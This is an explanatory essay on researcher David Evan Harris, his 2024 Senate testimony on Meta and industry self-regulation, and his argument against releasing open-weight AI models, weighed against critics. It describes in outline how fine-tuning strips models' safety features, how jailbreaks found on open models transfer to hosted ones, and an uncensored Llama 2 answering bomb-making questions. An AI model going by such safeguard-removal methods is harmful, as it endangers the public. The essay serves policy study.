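# David Evan Harris on the dangers of open-source AI and the case for regulation

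## Harris's career and his testimony about Meta

David Evan Harris is a researcher and lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley, who worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook, later renamed Meta, from 2018 to 2023. His best-known claim is that powerful AI models anyone can download are more dangerous than models kept on their makers' servers, and that AI laws should not exempt them. He made this argument to a United States Senate subcommittee in September 2024, in testimony that Justin Hendrix (2024) published in *Transcript*, a lightly edited record of the hearing. Most of his testimony concerned a broader claim, drawn from his years in the industry, that technology companies will not restrain themselves unless the law makes them. His case against the exemption depends on this broader claim, because an exemption would matter much less if companies reliably tested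 their models before irreversibly releasing them.

An AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. The maker of a hosted model keeps the weights private and takes users' requests through its own service, where it can filter them, close accounts, or change and withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the maker cannot recall the copies. People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, or train it further to change its behaviour, whether to adapt it to medical records or to strip out its refusals. Many people call such models "open source", although strictly the term covers only models released under a free licence with enough information to study and rebuild them. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who testified beside Harris, described openness as a gradient,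 since a site that distributes models can, for example, require people to identify themselves or show a training certificate before downloading. Harris told the senators that he found "open weights" the clearest term, and offered "unsecured" as another.

### From sociology to Meta

Harris is a sociologist by training. According to *David Evan Harris*, a profile from the University of California technology institute CITRIS, he earned a bachelor's degree in the political economy of environment and development at Berkeley and a master's in sociology at the University of São Paulo. He uses ethnography, in-depth interviews, surveys and scenario planning in his work. As a student, he interned with the White House's environmental council, and in 2004 he founded the Global Lives Project, a network of people building a video library of daily life around the world.

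From 2008 to 2018 he worked at the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, where he led research on media, philanthropy, governance and social movements. His title was at one time "social change agent". Personal Democracy's *David Evan Harris*, a speaker's biography from that period, describes the job as bringing a critical activist's perspective to the institute's work. So he was already something of an advocate when he arrived at Facebook, rather than an engineer who became disillusioned there.

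At Facebook, Harris joined the civic integrity team, which dealt with threats to elections and public debate, and was later a research manager on the Responsible AI team. According to CITRIS, the subjects he and his researchers covered included election integrity, hate speech, political violence, the harassment of activists and journalists, the fairness and governance of AI systems, and "coordinated inauthentic behavior", the company's term for networks of fake accounts that act together.

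He now teaches at Berkeley's Haas School of Business, where his courses include AI Ethics for Leaders, Civic Technology, Social Movements & Social Media, and Scenario Planning & Futures Thinking. Just Security's *David Evan Harris*, an author page with a photograph added in August 2026, still lists him as a Chancellor's Public Scholar and Haas faculty member at Berkeley. Tech Policy Press's *David Evan Harris* lists three policy posts outside the university: senior policy advisor at the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), a civil society group that promotes state bills; senior advisor for AI and elections at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University; and senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In June 2024, Miller (2024) described him to a trade readership in *Privacy Corner*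 as the researcher whom regulators and politicians turn to about AI and elections. Bay Area Science's *AI and Democracy* (2026) announced a Berkeley talk in March 2026 in which he and Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center would discuss how AI might amplify election misinformation that year.

### The hearing of September 17, 2024

Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired the hearing, which took place before the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists Harris and three other witnesses. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board until November 2023. William Saunders had worked on OpenAI's alignment team and resigned in February 2024. Mitchell had been a researcher at Google and now worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Nobody spoke for Meta, so what Harris told the senators about the company went uncontested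 at the hearing.

He asked them to remember that voluntary self-regulation does not work, that many of the remedies were already in bills and proposals before the committee, and that there was still time to act. On self-regulation, he cited companies' voluntary AI commitments to the White House and their accord on AI in elections. He called both positive steps but said he had seen "very little clear progress" towards the promises in them.

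Harris meant the remedies in a framework that Blumenthal had drafted with Senator Josh Hawley. He singled out legal liability for AI companies whose products cause harm, and a duty to build provenance data into AI-generated content, meaning labels, watermarks or signed records that show where it came from. Under questioning, he added the licensing and registration of AI systems and their makers, as in medicine and law, where practitioners who break the profession's code lose the right to practise. He also said the type of watermark matters, because anyone can crop a printed notice off the edge of a picture, while a hidden pattern in the pixels is much harder to remove. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for a company that gave proper notice, he named Google DeepMind's SynthID, saying that it looked good but that he hadn't tested it.

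His third point was that it was not too late to prevent harm. The harms he considered imminent were realistic video deepfakes, live audio deepfakes that could talk with millions of people at once, personalised calls spreading election disinformation, and large-scale automated sexual schemes aimed at children. At least one of these has since occurred, as AI-generated advertisements impersonating candidates had appeared in primary elections across the country by August 2026, according to Congressman Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026).

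Blumenthal also raised the usual objection, that regulation slows innovation and helps China. Harris answered with a collection of quotations from the heads of AI companies asking to be regulated. If they ask for rules, he reasoned, they presumably do not expect every rule to stifle them, and clear rules would cost them less than lawsuits under decades-old statutes or a different law in every state. This is his weakest argument, I think most readers would agree, since his own account of lobbyists gives a good reason not to take those quotations at face value. Toner's reply was better. After a rule change made banks pay for credit card fraud, she recalled, the banks developed better card security. (Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's summary, credits that example to Harris; the transcript has it as hers.)

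Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked for predictions about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually taken to mean AI roughly as capable as a human. Saunders put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10% or more. Harris declined to guess. He said his background was in bias, in deepfakes and elections, and more recently in harm to children. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, had invited him to conferences full of people who had devoted their careers to preventing AI from wiping out humanity, and as a sociologist he had found it hard to decide where he stood. But when the talk turned to policy, he found "almost no disagreement". Those researchers also wanted liability, licensing and registration, and many of them worried about deception and so wanted provenance too. Senators could therefore vote for any of these measures without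 first deciding when AGI would arrive.

This is sensible political advice, and Blumenthal agreed with it on the spot. But Harris overstated the common ground. A licence that depends on tests for racial bias would be quite different from one that depends on tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons. Saunders, the witness closest to the people Harris had met, emphasized testing by outsiders before and after release and security against the theft of models, neither of which was among the key solutions Harris named as common ground.

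### The two teams and the lobbyists

Harris told the senators that his two former teams at Meta, civic integrity and responsible AI, "do not exist" any more. He knew their work at first hand from his time there, but he had left the company the year before. In his spoken evidence he gave no date for either closure and did not explain whether Meta had dismissed the staff or moved them to other groups. The difference matters because a company that moves its election specialists to separate product teams loses their ability to object as a group but may keep their expertise, while a company that dismisses them loses both.

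Another insider, Katie Harbath, led Facebook's global government and politics team, and her publisher's description of her memoir also lists "the dismantling of the company's integrity teams" among its subjects. Hendrix (2026) recalls in *Katie Harbath on the 'Collision' of Tech and Democracy* that the two of them usually sat on opposite sides of the table, with Harbath defending the industry. The blurb is slight evidence and contains no figures, but it means that the story of dismantled teams does not come only from the company's opponents. Meta still has rules on content. In *Testimony of Neil Potts* (2025), Potts, a vice president for public policy, told the Senate Commerce Committee that he was responsible for developing and implementing the company's Community Standards, the rules on what people may post. The existence of those rules does not show how many people enforce them or how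 independently they work.

Harris's most direct evidence concerned California, where he had helped draft two bills on election deepfakes for CITED. He described lobbyists, some openly representing companies and others working behind industry groups, who came to legislators late in the process and asked them to change "shall" to "may". In a bill requiring companies to label AI-generated content, that change would make labeling optional, as it was before the law. He said sponsors of bold bills were also told they would have to weaken them, often over several rounds. Harris was in a position to see this happen, but he was also on the other side of the negotiation from the lobbyists. He named no company or clause, so a listener could not check whether any particular "shall" had been workable.

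Even so, his account is milder than the testimony the same subcommittee heard a year later, on September 9, 2025, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Hearing 119-255* (2025). Senator Coons (2025) summarized those witnesses as describing a company that put engagement ahead of safety, ignored warnings about risks to children, and then tried to stop its own researchers from studying the harm. Harris described incentives and accused nobody at Meta of suppressing research. His argument would hold even if everyone at the company had meant well.

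### Three stories about incentives

Harris heard two of his explanations from other people. Early in his time at Facebook, a friend of a friend learned that he had joined civic integrity and told him that the work sounded interesting but that they never joined teams like that, because "you can never show impact". An engineer who ships a feature can point to its users at the next performance review, but someone who keeps an election free of interference cannot prove that the interference would otherwise have happened. Harris heard versions of this across the industry. He had also heard of staff being asked to show that their work had reduced the number of public relations emergencies, which is impossible for the same reason.

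Mitchell, whose experience was at other companies, told the senators the same thing, which adds weight to what would otherwise be a single remark from an acquaintance. She said nobody wins promotion for "the bad headlines that never exist". Because people who work on safety and ethics rise more slowly, fewer of them become leaders, and people promoted for launching products continue to set the company's norms. Prevented harm may be somewhat easier to measure than the two of them suggested, since a platform can withhold a safeguard from a random sample of users and count the difference in, say, reports of harassment. But Harris worked on elections, and a platform cannot rerun a national election without a safeguard to see what the safeguard prevented.

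Harris said he knew that at least two of the largest technology companies used a story about a bear, though he did not explain how he knew. In the story, regulators are the bear and the companies are people running away from it. The bear catches the slowest, so a company only has to outrun one other, and the "optimal" amount to spend on trust and safety is whatever keeps some competitor looking worse. (The transcript gives the moral as "just don't be the second slowest", which must be a slip.) Such a standard sets no minimum. If the worst company halves its safety staff, every other company can make cuts too and keep its place. A fixed legal duty would change this, because regulators would then pursue every company that fell below a set level.

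The third story is Harris's own interpretation of events. In 2018 Facebook tried to make time on its platforms "time well spent" by showing people fewer viral videos and more from friends and family. He said this left a gap that TikTok filled, and that Facebook and Instagram were now fighting to win back users with Reels, which he called essentially the same viral videos they had tried to reduce. He concluded that when one company tries to be responsible, a less responsible one takes its place. Economists would recognise this as a collective action problem, in which each company might accept a limit that bound all of them, but a company that adopts it alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

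He gave no figures, and his causal claim is doubtful, because TikTok might have grown just as fast if Facebook had changed nothing. A platform also loses far more by giving up viral video, which is what many users come for, than by removing fake accounts. The other witnesses gave more closely relevant examples from AI companies. Saunders described OpenAI managers setting release dates before the amount of safety work was decided. Toner cited concerns inside OpenAI about the launch of its GPT-4o model, which came a day before a Google event that OpenAI knew might upstage it. Staff had doubted whether the company could fully carry out its safety commitments in time.

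### The wider cuts to trust and safety

Harris testified that trust and safety teams, which write and enforce a product's rules against abuse, had "shrunk dramatically" across the industry in the two years before the hearing. When Blumenthal asked whether this was true of every company, Harris cited "Big Tech Backslide", a report by the advocacy group Free Press that he had attached to his written testimony. He called it the most comprehensive study of the subject he had seen. He said companies had both dismissed staff and retreated from specific policies meant to protect elections. He also mentioned a press figure that Elon Musk had let go of 81% of Twitter's staff after buying the company. That figure covers the whole workforce, so it does not measure the cut to trust and safety.

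He told the senators that he had seen one exception, and warned that they would not like it. TikTok had been hiring many of the people the other companies had let go. This seems to conflict with the "time well spent" account, in which TikTok is the less responsible company that profits from someone else's restraint. Both can be true, since a company can promote viral video aggressively and still employ many moderators. But the hiring shows that competition had not pushed every large platform in the same direction, and Harris deserves some credit for volunteering a fact that complicated his case.

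Meta's policies have moved further since then, according to critics in Congress. In August 2026 Congressman Kevin Mullin and a coalition of 18 lawmakers wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the elections that November. They objected that Meta had ended its third-party fact-checking programme, under which it removed or demoted false content, and now relied on "Community Notes" written voluntarily by users. They also cited reports that the company had handed more of its privacy and integrity reviews to AI systems, with less human oversight. Mullin's office added that, the month before, Meta had launched an AI tool that made deepfakes from users' likenesses without their consent, and had withdrawn it shortly afterwards.

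This evidence supports Harris's narrower point that a company can drop measures it adopted voluntarily, but it doesn't prove that Facebook and Instagram became more dangerous to voters. Community Notes might correct some falsehoods that professional fact-checkers never reached, and nothing in the letter rules that out. The lawmakers' first question to Zuckerberg was how Meta's staffing and budget for election integrity in 2026 compared with 2020, when Harris still worked there, and with 2024, when he told the Senate that his teams were gone.

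## Harris's argument against releasing model weights, and the cases he cites

On March 3, 2023, someone posted Meta's new language model LLaMA on the forum 4chan, where anyone could download it. Meta had begun taking requests for access a week earlier, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). The company had offered the weights to researchers, reasoning that outside study would make such models more robust and less prone to bias and misinformation. The Decoder cited numerous Reddit comments saying Meta had granted access without asking many questions. Harris wrote about the leak in *The Guardian* that June. According to CITRIS's summary, he warned that anyone with adequate hardware could now run LLaMA and similar models without any safety systems, for instance to make misinformation more convincing.

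Meta had not meant to publish LLaMA, so the leak is evidence of how easily weights get out but has little bearing on whether a company should release them. Later that year, Meta deliberately released a successor, Llama 2. Harris set out his full case against such releases that December in a long article for Tech Policy Press, *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (2023). In January, IEEE Spectrum (2024) published a shorter version, "Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous", which repeats much of the article word for word. The word "uniquely" is stronger than the argument needs, since Harris admits in both versions that people can "jailbreak" hosted models, or get them to break their own rules, and adds only that "as these vulnerabilities are discovered, they can be fixed".

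Harris supported open source in general. His students had contributed about 439,000 words to Wikipedia, and his Global Lives Project had given the Internet Archive close to 500 hours of video under Creative Commons licences. But he disliked calling open-weight models "open source", partly because the term refers to licences, and criminals and hostile states do not care about licence terms. He preferred "unsecured", to convey both the maker's choice not to secure the weights and the threat to security.

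### The argument in outline

Harris does not number his premises, but the reasoning in the December article comes down to these:

1. People can put powerful models to seriously harmful uses, and safeguards prevent much of this.
2. The maker of a hosted model can watch for misuse, limit it and repair safeguards that fail. The maker of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies that run on other people's machines.
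3. Many of the people and groups who would misuse a powerful model could not train one, but they could download one.
4. The platforms through which the harm would reach its victims cannot yet reliably detect what AI models produce.
5. Nobody can reverse a release, so a developer who misjudges the danger cannot correct the mistake.

Harris concludes that developers should pause all new open-weight releases until they can show that nobody can repurpose the models for harm, and that the law should hold open-weight models to the same rules as hosted ones.

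The demand for equal rules is much easier to justify than the demand for a halt. Equal rules would make sense even if open-weight models were just as dangerous as hosted ones, but a halt makes sense only if they are more dangerous, by enough to outweigh their benefits. In practice the two demands overlap because, as Harris acknowledges, makers of hosted models would find the same rules much easier to follow.

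His condition for release is also very strict if taken literally, since almost any model that writes well could help a swindler. Elsewhere in the article he gives a more workable test, which is that removing a model's safety features should not cost significantly less than training a similar model from scratch. He wanted duties such as registration and risk audits to apply only to models above a threshold, since "not all unsecured models pose a threat". But he set no threshold for the pause, which would cover "all new releases of unsecured AI systems".

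### The nine reasons

Harris lists nine reasons why open-weight models are the best choice for "bad actors" in almost all cases. Most of them follow from the model running on a computer that isn't the developer's, so the list contains fewer than nine independent reasons.

Four of Harris's points concern the maker's inability to monitor or limit use. The maker of an open-weight model does not know who is using it or how, so it cannot monitor for abuse or bias. A hosted service can cap how much each user produces, but people who run their own copies are limited only by their hardware. Harris expected some of them to produce unlimited amounts of personalised propaganda. Without caps, they could also search huge collections of public or stolen records for people to scam or manipulate, or remove watermarks from other content on a large scale.

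Harris's next four points concern users' ability to remove a model's safeguards or retrain it. Researchers had shown that people can disable a model's safety features with surprisingly little effort, and that fine-tuning can make a model better at misinformation, persuasion or synthetic biology. Researchers had also used open-weight models to develop jailbreaks, some of which worked on hosted models too, so one company's release can weaken another company's safeguards. Harris also feared that altered models would help people design dangerous substances, but his evidence for this was thinner. Red-teamers, who test models for dangerous abilities, had found significant risks in early versions of GPT-4 and Claude 2. Both were hosted models, so the tests showed what an open-weight model of equal ability might do, and at the time Harris could not point to an open-weight model that capable.

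The remaining reason is that the maker cannot recall a released model. If Meta learned that an altered version of Llama 2 could design biological weapons, it would have no meaningful way to withdraw it. Harris called the decision to release "an irreversible imposition of risk upon society". His argument depends most on this point, because it makes the other problems permanent. A company that hosts a model may also neglect to monitor its users, but it can start monitoring them later.

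### Who would misuse the models, and how the harm spreads

Harris divided the people he worried about by their resources. Individuals with little technical skill could already do serious harm, above all by making sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent. Other harms require staff, hardware and some expertise. He called groups with these resources "sophisticated threat actors", and included militaries, intelligence agencies, criminal syndicates and terrorist organisations. He wrote that there were hundreds or even thousands of such groups worldwide, but that very few could train anything close to the latest open-weight models. Training a highly capable model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which groups can avoid by downloading one whose weights have been released. He compared his position to nuclear non-proliferation, which tries to keep weapons in as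 few hands as possible even though it cannot abolish them.

This reasoning applies better to a criminal gang than to Russia, China and Iran, the countries he expected to interfere in the 2024 elections. By his own account, the few groups able to train their own models were mostly the militaries and intelligence agencies of wealthy states, so keeping weights private might do least to hinder some of the actors he feared most. The nuclear comparison also fails in one respect, because a released model, unlike a warhead, can be copied for free and supply every group at once. This makes it more valuable to prevent the first release of a dangerous model, and a company achieves much less by withholding its model after another has released one that is equally good.

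Harris argued that most of these harms also need a distribution channel, such as a social network, messaging service, search engine or advertising platform. For biological and chemical weapons, the equivalent is what he called an "attack surface", such as a company that makes custom genetic material. He therefore wanted rules for platforms and suppliers as well as for AI developers. Releasing a model would endanger elections less if platforms could reliably identify AI-generated content, but in 2023 they could not do so at scale. Sexual images of children do not need a distribution channel, because an offender can make them at home and never post them.

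Harris's main election example was an audio deepfake in Slovakia in which the losing candidate seemed to discuss buying votes. Harris thought it might have affected a very close result. But he did not identify the software used to make the recording, so the example supports his concern about distribution channels, not his concern about open weights.

### Llama 2 and GPT-4chan

Meta released Llama 2 with a 27-page "Responsible Use Guide". Other developers ignored the guide and made "Llama 2 Uncensored", a version without the safety features, which anyone could download free from Hugging Face. One of Harris's undergraduates told him that installing it took 15 minutes on a MacBook Pro with an older M1 processor and 32 gigabytes of memory. The student asked the model how to build a bomb from household materials and how to kill as many people as possible on a fixed budget. Harris described its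 answers as "compelling, if not fully coherent".

This proves that misuse was possible without special skill or equipment, but not that the instructions would have worked. Incoherent advice on explosives may endanger the reader more than anyone else. Harris also did not compare the answers with what the student could have found through a search engine, the comparison his critics consider decisive.

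In an older case, a developer created GPT-4chan by fine-tuning a model to produce hate speech in the style of 4chan, and advertised it as the most horrible model on the internet. The original model had been released by EleutherAI, a nonprofit founded in 2020 to build an open replica of OpenAI's GPT-3. Hugging Face eventually took GPT-4chan down, which Harris noted was uncommon, but users had already downloaded it more than 1,500 times and it remained freely available elsewhere.

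In this case, somebody had actually retrained an open-weight model for abuse, and removing it from one site did not get back the copies already downloaded. Harris wrote about the hateful posts and messages that people *could* produce with it, so his account is not evidence that it harmed particular victims. The removal may still have done some good, since 1,500 downloads is a small number for a popular site, and anyone else who wanted the model then had to look for another copy.

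### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Harris's strongest case is the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, because people had already used it to do serious harm. Runway, an AI company in New York, released it in October 2022. The model built on Runway's earlier work with a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, and another company, Stability AI, supplied the computing power. The training images came from LAION-5B, a huge index of online pictures and captions compiled by the nonprofit LAION.

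In June 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, reported that offenders were using the model to make abuse images. Some had fine-tuned open models on pictures of real victims to make new images of the same children. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) reports that, in a sample of online communities devoted to such abuse, photorealistic AI images made up about 1% of the abuse files that members shared. This share stayed fairly stable, but the proportion of the AI images that looked photographic rose from about 66% to 82.8%. More realistic images make it harder for investigators to tell which pictures show a real child in danger.

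The Observatory's researchers then compared the training data, LAION-5B, with databases of known abuse images using hashes, digital fingerprints that let software recognise a picture. They looked for further cases with classifiers and searches for similar images. That December, David Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) reported many hundreds of instances of child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, and LAION immediately took the dataset down. This did not change models already trained on it, and Thiel also wanted the old model gone. According to Fortune (2023), he said that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download", and criticised Civitai, a model-sharing site popular with people who make AI pornography.

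Hugging Face and Civitai were still offering the model in 2024. In May, representatives of CITED, the group Harris advises, contacted Thorn, which spent several months advising him and his co-author David Willner on an article. They asked both platforms why they hosted the model, and published the replies in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). A Hugging Face spokesperson did not answer the question directly, but said the company did not tolerate abuse material and encouraged people to use a safer version. Users had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than six million times in the previous month, according to Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute. Civitai replied that it did not know what data the model had been trained on, and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

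Thorn and the Observatory had published such evidence more than a year earlier. Civitai had also pledged to follow child safety principles that Thorn helped draw up, and Civitai and Hugging Face had co-written a paper on how to carry them out. This supports what Harris told the Senate about voluntary commitments a few weeks later.

On August 29, 2024, the model disappeared from Hugging Face. Harris and Willner called this a triumph and said it was "seemingly in response to our questions". Hugging Face told them it had not removed the model. Thorn still treated Runway's role as unconfirmed that November, but Runway had already acknowledged the removal in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The statement described a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. Harris had written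 to Runway only days before the removal, so he may well have prompted the decision, but the timing is the only evidence of this.

The removal did little to limit access to the model. Thorn found that GitHub and Civitai still offered it. By September 7, nine days after Runway took its copy down, an account called "SD v1.5 community" had put the model back on Hugging Face. The download counter for that copy showed 3.77 million in one snapshot of Hugging Face and 2.36 million in a later one, so it evidently measures recent downloads rather than the total. Software can download the same file many times, so these figures don't count people, but the copy was clearly in heavy use. Other users posted archives. A contributor whom Hugging Face labels as staff added a set of the model's weights to one of them, Comfy Org's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, according to its history.

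Something similar happened in 2025, when Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced a ban on models designed to imitate real people. Users had made nonconsensual pornography with some of these models. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removing the models, and users organised on Discord to archive them. 404 Media found that they had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face.

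Stable Diffusion 1.5 therefore shows both that serious misuse happened and that recalling a released model does not work. It is less clear that cleaner training data would have prevented the harm. Thorn thought better practice by the original developers would probably have had only a limited effect, because offenders mostly used versions that hobbyists and informal groups had trained further on adult sexual content. This supports Harris's warning about fine-tuning, but it suggests that regulating the original developer alone would not solve the problem. The model was also small and soon out of date, so a law that covered only the largest AI systems would have missed it. Harris's proposals avoided this gap by also counting any model that makes highly realistic images as high-risk.

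### Meta's defence and its policy in 2026

Meta first defended LLaMA as a help to research and later, as Harris noted, defended its open releases as "democratizing" AI. By August 2026 its main argument was about power. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg called "balance of power" the foundation of safety and rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) quotes his argument that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, so large institutions will gain power over individuals if those laboratories lead.

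Harris had already agreed in 2023 that no single entity should control access to AI. He hoped to spread access through publicly funded computing and competition law, while keeping the most powerful models hosted. Zuckerberg leaves out that possibility when he presents the choice as one between open release and near-absolute power. But Harris's article does not fully address the risk that a company will cut off a customer or change a hosted model without warning. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them, so the irreversibility that Harris fears also protects honest users.

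Meta does not release the weights of all its models. It kept those of its first Muse Spark model private in April 2026, and when it launched version 1.3 in September it had not decided whether to publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, under a permissive licence. On October 15 it published the weights of a much larger model, as announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). This model was version 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), so Meta had already launched its successor. The licence restricts commercial use, although many developers pay nothing, so the model is open-weight but not open source in the strict sense. Muse Spark Open can carry out long programming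 tasks and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, whereas Harris's student needed only a laptop to run an altered Llama 2.

Meta gave the model extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks. It also tested the model for the most severe dangers under its Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which sets thresholds that a model must meet before release. By adopting such thresholds, Meta has accepted part of Harris's argument, that some models are too dangerous to release. But Meta wrote the thresholds and judged for itself that the model had met them. In the same announcement, it encouraged developers to fine-tune the model, which Harris says is how users can undo safety training. Meta published detailed test results with the weights but said that a full evaluation report would follow "soon", so anyone who found a fault in the report would be too late to stop the release.

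## Whether open-weight models add risk: critics, studies and experiments

Harris's critics mostly accept that people misuse open-weight models, but they doubt that keeping the weights private would prevent much of this misuse, and some fear it would create a worse problem. They were usually arguing with a school of thought rather than with Harris himself. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, published one of the fullest versions of their case in July 2023, five months before Harris's long article. He was replying to a white paper that proposed standards and licences for the most capable models. Harris's article addresses several of the same objections.

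### Power and defence

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can build any of these so that it cannot be used for harm. A company can therefore comply with a law requiring safe models only by keeping the weights and offering the public a restricted service, while its own staff still have the full model. Howard thought this arrangement could not last if AI became extremely powerful, because everyone shut out would have a reason to steal the weights, bribe somebody for them, or spend the roughly $100 million needed to train a rival.

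The part about theft seemed more plausible a year later. William Saunders, who testified beside Harris in the Senate, said in Hendrix's transcript that for long periods he or hundreds of other OpenAI employees could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Harris's case for hosted models depends on their makers being able to keep the weights secure.

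Howard wanted everyone to have the full models because, he argued, most people would use them to create and protect, and a wide range of experts would spot threats that one company's staff would miss. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also saw "significant value" in open models for strengthening cybersecurity. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 statement by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, among the works arguing that open weights could improve research, competition and transparency. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, contrasts Washington, which increasingly treats AI as a security asset to lock away, with Beijing, which uses open-source AI to spread Chinese technology through world markets.

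Harris, a long-time supporter of open source, wanted to spread access through competition law and public computing programmes such as the federal National AI Research Resource. He would also give vetted researchers and civil society groups access to models before and after release, except where a model might help design biological or chemical weapons. This answers part of Howard's point about defenders. But somebody has to do the vetting, and an amateur who might have found a flaw that no expert thought to look for would probably not get access.

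Some critics dispute the claim that open weights spread power. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, calls open-source AI a false promise because a few companies in the United States and China control the infrastructure that AI depends on. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also denies that open models break up oligopolies. Taking a legal position close to Harris's, he argues that open and proprietary systems should meet the same standards, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research. Even Kapoor and colleagues, who are friendlier to openness, doubt that it will reduce concentration in chips and computing, though they do find that open weights spread the power to decide what a model may say. The public computing Harris proposes would spread that power only if its operators let users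 alter the models.

### Rules for uses, partial release and determined attackers

Howard would regulate the use of AI but not its development. A hospital that uses a model to treat patients would face strict rules, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. He reasoned that models do no harm until somebody uses them, so "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity".

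Such rules work well for a hospital, which regulators can find and penalise. They work much less well against the people Harris worries about, who would ignore laws on use as readily as licence terms. Harris would therefore make developers liable for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and extend some liability to the sites and cloud services that host models. Kapoor and colleagues object that the developer of an open model has little ability to monitor or prohibit what others do with it, so such duties may be impossible to meet. Harris could accept this point, since the developer's lack of control is his main complaint. The two sides are closer on biology. Howard suggested securing the benchtop machines that print DNA, and Harris wanted suppliers of custom genetic material to tighten their checks.

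The tiers that Harris favoured would classify almost every model a company would advertise as higher-risk, though small research models might fall below the thresholds. A model would count as higher-risk if it met any one of several criteria, including more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, more than 10 billion parameters (roughly, weights) or a training cost above $100,000. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 family would cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices, sixty times the cost threshold.

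Margaret Mitchell's gradient of openness allows for a compromise in which a site screens people before they download a model. Harris, who spoke immediately after her, told the senators that once a company releases weights, "you never get them back". Screening can still reduce the number of people who have a model and leave a record of who they are. But Meta's application form did not stop the first LLaMA from leaking. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes a stricter version, with tougher conditions for more advanced systems and, in future, some weights available only to verified users for approved purposes. That would be compatible with Harris's tiers, but, as with Meta's form, one recipient could pass on a copy.

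Many supporters of open weights add that determined attackers will get powerful AI anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* sums up their view as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". It reports that more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, backed this view in an open letter. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities".

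Harris answers this with his comparison to nuclear non-proliferation, where partial success still counts. Jeffries, in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, mocks such comparisons as the view of an elite that thinks ordinary people are too stupid to be trusted. That criticism doesn't apply to Harris, whose list of dangerous users is mostly armies, intelligence agencies and criminal gangs. A harder question for him is whether those users gain much from open weights when they can also open an account with a hosted service and deceive it.

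### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues tried to turn that question into a method. By marginal risk they mean the harm that open models add beyond what people could already do with hosted models, search engines or older tools. Some of the team worked for Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and GitHub, which release or host open models, so they were not disinterested. Still, their method, adapted from computer security, does not presuppose an answer. It asks an analyst to do six things for each kind of misuse:

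1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Two of Harris's examples come out differently.

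Harris warns that Russia, China and Iran could use open-weight models to produce personalised election disinformation on a huge scale. Governments ran such operations long before language models existed, and platforms already looked for networks of fake accounts, though Harris says they have cut the staff who do this. There is little evidence that open-weight models add to this risk. Kapoor and colleagues examined a 2023 analysis by Musser, who found that language models make propaganda cheaper to write but did not establish that there was demand for more of it or that it changed anyone's mind. Writing also probably costs less than maintaining accounts and hiding them from moderators. New defences could focus on how accounts behave, regardless of who or what wrote the posts, and Harris himself proposed limiting the reach of accounts not verified as human. The main uncertainty is whether future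 models will become much more persuasive.

At the 2024 hearing, Senator Blumenthal said that OpenAI had recently revealed that a group linked to the Iranian government was using ChatGPT, a hosted model, to write for social media and blogs. So at least one of the states on Harris's list had not needed open weights. But OpenAI caught the group, which it could not have done if the group had run a model on its own computers.

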